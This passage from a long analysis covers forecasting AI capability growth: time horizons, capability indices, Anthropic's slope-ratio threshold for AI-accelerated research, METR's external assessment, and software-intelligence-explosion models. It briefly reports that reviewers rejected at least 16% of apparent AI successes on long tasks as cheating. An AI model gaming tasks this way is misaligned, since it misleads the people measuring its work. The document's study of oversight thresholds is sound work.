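Cotra gave more weight to the individual results than to the 12-hour figure, which she didn't take literally. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications. Both were imperfect, but either would take a person weeks or months to write.

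Much of the error came from the choice of period used to estimate the doubling time. Doubling from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours at the rate since 2019 (every 196 days) gives 20 hours at the end of 2026. The rate since 2023 on the same version of the tasks (every 165 days) gives 26 hours, and the rate since 2024 (every 109 days) gives 62. Cotra's median was close to 26 hours.

Cotra also gives a reason horizons might grow faster than any of these rates. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months is largely a collection of shorter jobs. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on much larger projects, with other agents assigning the work and keeping records. Cotra doubts this will work completely, since people on long projects benefit from understanding the whole. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring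 difficulty by how long a large team would need, because the time a team needs and the time one person needs diverge for tasks of this length.

Cotra's new guess in March was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. The press report on METR's November update put the leading models at about a working week, or 40 hours, which would be at the upper end of the January forecast and well below the March one. But METR's new tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind, and the year isn't over.

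### Forecasts that were too high

Other predictions were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress did speed up in 2025, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days compared with every 185 days in 2024, but there was no very large jump.

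*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, included a curve on which AI time horizons double faster and faster. One reader in a LessWrong discussion started by tdo pointed out that this curve reached 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from February or March 2026, still had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Another reader noted that the scenario put the best score on SWE-bench, the software-bug test, at 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual best score was about 75%.

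### From an index score to hours of work

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a formula for turning a capability score C, on the paper's original scale, into a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The team fitted the formula to a random 60% of the models that had both a score and a horizon, then tested it on the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, so the score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. Because the team chose the test models at random, the 0.85 shows how well the formula fills gaps among known models. It is much weaker evidence of how well the formula predicts models beyond the range of the data.

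Converting public ECI scores back to the original scale gives a rough check of the trends against newer models. The GPT-6 Astra score comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Model | ECI | Horizon from the formula | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 3.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
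| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 6.5 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 36 hours | About a working week |

The formula's predictions are too low for both Claude models, as expected given their strength in software engineering. The close match for GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because METR's result is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, and the index now draws on time horizons.

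*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the same formula for a long-range forecast. The best models had gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and the paper extended this trend to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. It gives the corresponding time horizon as 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours. For a score of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The forecast is therefore for tasks that would take a person working full time about a year or more.

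On the public scale, 4.4 is about 192. A line that reaches 192 in October 2028 passes through 161 in June 2026 and 166 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June, almost on the line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about seven months before the line reaches that score. One model is weak evidence of a faster trend, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in the same month that capabilities at Anthropic were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace.

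A close fit to past models does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Two formulas that fitted past models almost perfectly gave predictions for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon that differed by a factor of 2.5. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) related capability scores to time horizons for 14 reasoning models, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used a similar method with Anthropic's version of the index, with an R² above 0.99, and predicted 40.3 hours. METR's result, "at least 16 hours", is compatible with both predictions.

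The second forecast also gave 5.5 hours at 80% reliability, well above the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured. Forecast error may not explain all of the difference, because METR tested an early version of the model and the index score was for the launch version. The follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, cites a substantial gap between the two versions on cybersecurity tests.

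Trends that predict benchmark results well may not predict progress on workplace tasks. Naam found that from June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A forecaster can always find some past trend that fits what happened later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reduces this freedom by putting eight curves through the same test. In each formula, y is the measure of capability and t the time in years:

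| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The data decide whether and when it bends | One change of pace |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c × ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
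| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

Epoch AI applied the curves to four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, the test of unusual machine-learning problems. Because the second metric is logarithmic, a single straight line means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

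The researchers fitted each curve to the models up to a cutoff date and used it to predict the later ones. They then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated this. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They had chosen in advance to rank the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

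They also varied which models to include, using either every record-setter or only the main numbered releases of three large companies. Two further versions used daily values so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. They also left out single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, to see whether a different curve would come out best. Their main conclusions were the same in every version.

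For ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the test gave strong evidence that progress has sped up since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best across these three metrics. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line did best, and there was no sign of acceleration.

One possible explanation for the WeirdML result is that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at the test's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The result could also be due to chance, because only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The other three metrics consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other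 kinds of work.

### What so few models can distinguish

The test supports the claim that progress sped up, but provides little evidence about which curve progress will follow. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the split on any one metric, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The six-month window is part of the reason. Suppose ECI is now rising by 14 points a year. Over six months, it would gain 7 points if that pace stays constant and 7.5 if the pace grows by 30% a year. That difference is too small to detect, because the 90% interval for a recent leading model is about six points wide. Over three years, however, the gains would be 42 and 64 points.

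The curve that performed best also benefits from hindsight. By 2026 the researchers knew that reasoning models were a natural place to divide the data, but a forecaster in mid-2024 had no such models to fit a second line to. The three metrics are not independent either, because ECI and the mathematics index share some mathematics tests.

A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the speed-up on ECI to April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards. On time horizons, it dates the speed-up to October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

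*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how often such a break would appear by chance. The team simulated benchmark histories in which capabilities improved at a constant rate, then searched them for a speed-up. On average, the method falsely detected one in 38% of the histories, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. When the simulated pace did double, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. On the real data it found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under the team's threshold of 2.

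The same paper found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year. The result depends heavily on where the line starts. With Epoch AI's current scores, a line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 131 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The paper's line probably came closer because it included older, weaker models, which make the slope steeper.

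### Why effective compute has had no comparable test

None of the effective-compute estimates in the earlier sections has been tested this way. Ho and colleagues' cross-validation did not involve predicting later models. Hoffmann and colleagues did make a prediction when they trained Chinchilla, but it was about how to divide compute between model size and data, not how fast methods improve from year to year.

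Forecasts of an index score are easier to check than forecasts of effective compute, because anyone can later look up the score. Effective compute is the amount of compute an older method would need to match a newer model, and nobody tests older methods at today's scale. Researchers instead infer the efficiency gain from the capability that training compute can't explain, which makes the estimate very hard to contradict.

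The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can fit almost any score, because it attributes to better methods any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. It attributed the trend up to 2025 to growth in compute plus a sixfold efficiency gain each year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the best score rose faster than before, by about one unit in 15 months. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the same formula would attribute a gain of more than 20-fold a year to better methods. Even a forecast made in advance would have been hard to prove wrong, because the paper's range for the yearly efficiency gain runs from 1× to 50×.

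Forecasts of catch-up progress are easier to check because they concern the compute that real models used. But scoring the 20-fold and 13-fold forecasts that Scher and a critic made for the year to September 2026 requires compute figures that many developers keep secret. Epoch AI's best estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, so the ratio of two of them is uncertain by a factor of almost 5 if the errors are independent. Such estimates might distinguish 20-fold progress from threefold, but not from 13-fold.

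Public training contests would allow a cleaner test. In the contest Gundlach analysed, a forecaster could publish a predicted rate of improvement for the coming year and then compare it with the winning entry, though the result would apply only to small models.

### Scoring a forecast after the index has changed

METR and Epoch AI have both revised their measures since people began to extrapolate them, and a revision can change which forecasts look accurate. Version 1.0 of METR's tasks gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 2.3 hours, which lay between the two forecasts from March 2025. Version 1.1 raised it to 3.6 hours, above both. But the forecasts started from the version 1.0 estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fair comparison must also use that model's new estimate. Revisions affect forecasts of growth rates less than forecasts of levels because, as ErnestScribbler found, doubling times are more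 stable than individual horizons.

So far, ECI scores have moved little compared with the trend. Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 to 153.1, a difference of less than a month's progress. Anthropic's internal index moved more. The company used 11 evaluations instead of 25 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the values for older models also shifted. The predicted horizons fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview and from 18.8 to 15.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, though neither model had changed.

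Forecasts about tasks longer than eight hours also depend partly on how carefully staff look for cheating. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on such tasks in version 1.1.

The strictest approach is to score each forecast on the version of METR's task suite that existed when the forecaster made it. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so this is possible for any model that has attempted the old tasks. But an old version may not measure newer models well. Version 1.0, for example, had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to estimate a 12-hour time horizon precisely. METR has re-estimated some older models on the new tasks, so another option is to use those models' two results to convert forecasts from one version to the other. This conversion is least certain for the newest models, because the old tasks are too easy for them.

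## Company safety thresholds based on these metrics

AI companies have also used these measures in their safety policies to decide when a model needs new tests or stronger protection. An error of 20% is often acceptable in a forecast, but it can matter more to a company that has promised to act when progress doubles, because the company may have to decide whether the true increase is 1.7-fold or twofold.

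### Tests after a set increase in effective compute

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after any increase in effective compute of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

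How often such rules lead to a test depends on the efficiency gain. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and methods become g times more efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5g a year, and an increase by a factor of m takes ln(m) / ln(5g) years:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Months to 2× (OpenAI) | Months to 4× (Anthropic) | Months to 6× (Google DeepMind) |
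|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 3× | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

The companies could measure their own models, so they did not need published estimates of g. Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through results such as test-set loss, which a developer can compare with the loss curve of an older training recipe.

This method requires extrapolating the older curve, as usual, and it also works badly for reasoning models. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which is more than a fourfold step, but such training may not lower a model's loss on ordinary text at all. The time limits in the policies partly made up for this problem.

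In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold multiple but applied it to automated tests in risky areas, and it lengthened the time limit to six months. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting stronger safeguards in place and running a follow-up assessment.

OpenAI left the multiple out of its April 2025 revision, which covers every frontier model the company plans to release. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models at the time of publication. The company now says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

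### From a multiple to a doubled pace

Anthropic also used effective compute to define a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the October 2024 version, the effective compute of the world's most capable model would have to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. If compute had grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the average would have been 15-fold and the threshold 225-fold. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore changed the threshold by a factor of more than four.

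The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two alternative criteria. One is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which would require both of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
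- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. Effective compute remains in a footnote, as an example. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth (9²). If compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which is three times its usual pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers an even larger speed-up for the researchers themselves.

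Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop training. Its own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by a powerful state could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

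### AECI and the slope ratio

Anthropic tracks its overall pace of progress with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic (2026) used the index in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. A day after publication, it changed the index's name in the card to avoid confusion with the public one. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the card, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined this data with Epoch AI's, but few results connect the two sets, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

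To look for an acceleration, Anthropic splits the history at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part and divides one slope by the other:

slope ratio = AECI points per year after the split / AECI points per year before it

A ratio of 2 means the index has risen twice as fast since the split as before it. The units cancel, so the size of a point doesn't matter, as long as it is the same all along the scale.

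For Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the split. The company's figures from shortly afterwards help to explain that wide range. A line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. In a simplified version of the calculation, the later segment runs from a model on the old line to Mythos Preview, released T years afterwards:

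slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

This gives a ratio of 3.6 when the split is two months before Mythos Preview, 1.9 at six months and 1.4 at a year. One unusually good model can therefore produce almost any ratio above 1. Mythos Preview's score was also less certain than those of earlier models because most of the benchmarks had become too easy for it.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal scatter. It did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic fits the lines to models that set a record and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. This is a reasonable way to measure the frontier, but the first new result after the jump, which gave no sign of a faster trend, could not lower the ratio.

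According to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It attributed the jump to human research, not to AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn there was more to go on than a single jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the result of eleven weeks' work with the company's internal data. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported. The estimates compare the period since October 2025 with the one from March 2024 to October 2025:

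| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The overall judgment applies to well-specified tasks and also draws on evidence outside the index. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and forecasts, but could not publish them. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can therefore check the 1.9× figure only roughly, and they can hardly check the reasons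 for trusting "about 2×".

Several details affect how much to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In METR's favour, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it probably wasn't looking for one.

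### The August risk report

Anthropic had already faced this question in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less definite in the private version, which METR read. There it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

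In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of research, not the harm a particular model could do.

METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report, from February. It found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before fully automating it.

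### A jump, a change of slope or both

A slope ratio of 1.9 does not by itself show that progress is continuing at a faster pace. Suppose Anthropic's models kept improving by 13.6 points a year but gained an extra 5.8 points in a single jump halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to models released at even intervals that year would rise by about 22 points, or 1.6 times the old pace, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump.

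After a one-off jump, later models' scores should follow a new line parallel to the old one, whereas if progress has sped up, they should keep moving further above the old line. Mowshowitz considers a jump at Mythos Preview a valid reading of the public models, though not a convincing one. The unreleased models in METR's data make that reading harder to defend, because they continue the steeper trend and raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

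dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's published graph with other lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. With the change of slope delayed by ten weeks, to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from the new model, the figure was 1.69. Epoch AI found the same combination of a jump and a steeper trend when reasoning models arrived, so the pattern isn't far-fetched.

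dprkay also tried leaving out the Mythos models. The remaining trend, mostly Opus models, had recently risen by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. At those rates the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones, so at least one of the slopes can't last. Anthropic may have used Mythos models to train the newer Opus ones, which would then be catching up with an existing capability. A ratio estimated from the Opus models alone would overstate progress at the frontier.

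A reader made these fits from a published chart, and they have few points on either side of the split. They are consistent with METR's view that some acceleration took place, but they suggest the lasting speedup could be closer to 1.6 times than to 2. dprkay guesses that Anthropic was moving about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached roughly twice the old pace.

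The index is too noisy to show whether the ratio is just below or just above 2. The later line in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, so at a ratio of 1.9 the earlier line rises by about 15. Changing the ratio from 1.9 to 2.0 makes a difference of 1.5 points after a full year. In two pairs on the graph that dprkay takes to be earlier and later versions of the same model, the scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

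### How soon an acceleration shows

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports simulations in which a real doubling was usually detected within two or three months, but 38% of the steady simulated histories gave a false alarm. If someone thought a doubling was 50% likely beforehand and used a method that never missed one, they should be about 72% confident after a positive result (1 / 1.38). At the lowest and highest false-alarm rates in the simulations, 14% and 54%, their confidence should be 88% and 65%, respectively.

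This calculation fits the situation in April 2026 better than the one in November. In April, Anthropic had a single model far above the line, and a false alarm was a serious possibility. By November, METR had about a year of data since the split, including several models above the old trend, and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes steady progress. But the interval is valid only if METR chose a suitable split and baseline. Other choices give values as low as 1.1, which is close to no acceleration.

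The simulations also resembled a whole industry's record more than one company's. Anthropic has released fewer models, and its index changes when it replaces benchmarks, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. A revision that lowers the early scores or raises the late ones changes the slope ratio even if no new model is released. A fair test would fix the benchmarks, the split and the formula now, then apply them to models released over the next six months.

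### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain. Taken literally, that estimate would mean Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before with AI's help and would have been improving them about 1.2 times as fast without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reported this. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

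Ruling out compute leaves several other possible causes. According to dprkay, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted ranked recruitment among the top two causes. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, offers a more specific rival explanation. On the public ECI, OpenAI accounted for almost all of the 2024 acceleration. Its pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace stayed the same then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If OpenAI's doubling came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic's could have come from the same change, made later. Nobody credits AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough at the time.

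METR's figures fit this account fairly well. The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes all developers, as it should if Anthropic's earlier pace was slow compared with its rivals'. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. It also lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The earlier pace matters for the threshold because Anthropic promised to compare the new pace with the fastest sustained progress it had observed without significant help from AI. If that includes OpenAI's progress after 2024, the ratio would be well below 2.

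The account explains less about why the faster pace has lasted. As Cotra understands it, METR thinks several causes may have started the acceleration but automation is probably sustaining it. METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against the alternative. There is good public evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, weaker evidence that the pace has fully doubled, and still weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

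Anthropic's wording, however, requires only that the company expect a doubling and that AI's role in it be "plausible". It does not require an observed doubling or proof of the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, published the same week, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

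### Loss at OpenAI and an index at Google DeepMind

OpenAI has released data much like the loss measurements that Anthropic proposed in 2023. The data are losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which measure how well each model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code before any post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

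Developers can't raise this measure by training for exams, so it supports the view that something changed in early 2026. But seven times the fall in loss doesn't mean seven times the progress. To convert the fall in loss into effective compute, a researcher would need to know how an older recipe's loss on the same code falls with compute. We also can't use the data to separate better methods from larger training runs, and we can't infer what happened at Anthropic from OpenAI's models.

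Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

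Nobody outside the two companies can put Google DeepMind's index and AECI on one scale, so the contrast could come from the benchmarks. It could also reflect a real difference in the research, if Anthropic uses AI more effectively or started from a slower pace. Each company relied on judgment to explain its own above-trend model. Anthropic credited human research for Mythos Preview, and Google DeepMind credited investment for Argon.

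A steady index doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI either. If new ideas become harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. That could reconcile the October report with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind's AI work, said in an interview a few weeks later. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in November.

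## Forecasts of transformative AI that depend on effective compute

Forecasters use effective compute to estimate when AI might become transformative, which usually means changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A simple forecast estimates how much effective compute a transformative model would need and how fast effective compute is growing. The efficiency gain makes up a large part of that growth. In more elaborate forecasts, it also affects how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

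### The rates that forecasters assumed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model with the methods of that year. It used several comparisons with biology, ranging from the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood (about 10²⁴ FLOP) to that of all nervous systems over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). Cotra weighted these anchors, then assumed that the requirement would fall over time as methods improved and that the affordable amount of compute would rise as chips got cheaper and budgets grew.

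Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, a gain of only 1.3× to 1.4× a year. Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months for image classification. According to the Epoch AI essay, Cotra chose a slower rate partly because developers may improve faster on benchmarks than on the tasks that matter. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. The essay cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated efficiency gains, and it puts her more recent estimate in the 2030s.

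In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that training compute and efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2×) a year. Effective compute would therefore grow tenfold a year and reach about 100,000 times GPT-4's level by the end of 2027. His efficiency rate is close to Ho and colleagues' figure for language models. Aschenbrenner counted gains from reasoning, tools and other post-training separately, whereas Ho's later best guess of 10× a year includes post-training.

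The *AI 2027* scenario's assumption about algorithmic progress is available only second-hand. The wiki page *ai 2027* reproduces a passage from Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, that attributes about half of all AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress. If training compute grew fivefold a year, an equal contribution from algorithmic progress would also be about fivefold a year.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Years for a tenfold gain |
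|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.3× to 1.4× | 6.6 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.1 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 3.2× | 2.0 |
| *AI 2027*, inferred from the newsletter | about 5× | 1.4 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.3) |

Cotra's rate is below even the low end of Ho's interval, while the other two forecasts are well inside it.

### How far the date moves

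Suppose transformative AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, physical training compute grows fourfold a year and methods become g times more efficient each year. The time to reach the target is:

years = ln(10,000) / ln(4 × g)

| Efficiency gain per year | Years if compute grows 4× a year | Date, starting in December 2026 | Years if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.4 | May 2031 | 13.3 |
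| 3× | 3.7 | August 2030 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 2.5 | June 2029 | 4.0 |

Raising the rate of efficiency improvement from 2× to 10× brings the date forward by less than two years. The effect is this small because physical compute accounts for much of the growth in effective compute in every case. If physical compute didn't grow, the same change would bring the date forward by more than nine years, assuming that efficiency would improve just as fast on a fixed amount of compute.

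Errors in the target can matter more. At an efficiency gain of 3× a year, every extra factor of 10 in the target adds about 11 months. A target off by a factor of 100 therefore shifts the date about as much as changing the yearly efficiency gain from 2× to 10×. Cotra's anchors spanned 17 orders of magnitude, which would take almost 16 years to cross at the same pace.

### Returns to software research

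The calculation above uses a fixed rate, but AI could raise the rate by doing some of the research. Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, modelled this feedback in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds. The report defines takeoff as the period between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it, each of which has its own effective-compute requirement. The model calculates efficiency growth from how much research people and AI do. According to the Epoch AI essay, Davidson also allowed for progress that appears only on benchmarks.

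Whether the feedback can sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips depends on the "returns to software R&D", a parameter that Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call r:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

If doubling all the research ever done also doubles efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount done each month rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much new research as the one before, but the AI researchers work 2^r times as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2 / 2^r, or 2^(1 − r). If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.5, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, they take 8.5 and 12 months, and progress slows. If r is 1, every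 doubling takes six months. A self-sustaining acceleration, or "software intelligence explosion", therefore requires r to be above 1.

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort:

r = ln(yearly efficiency gain) / ln(yearly growth in cumulative effort)

In an invented case where cumulative effort doubles every year, the estimate depends on the efficiency gain and on how much of that gain came from research:

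| Measured efficiency gain | r if research produced all of it | r if half of it came from larger training runs (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 10× a year | 3.32 | 1.66 |

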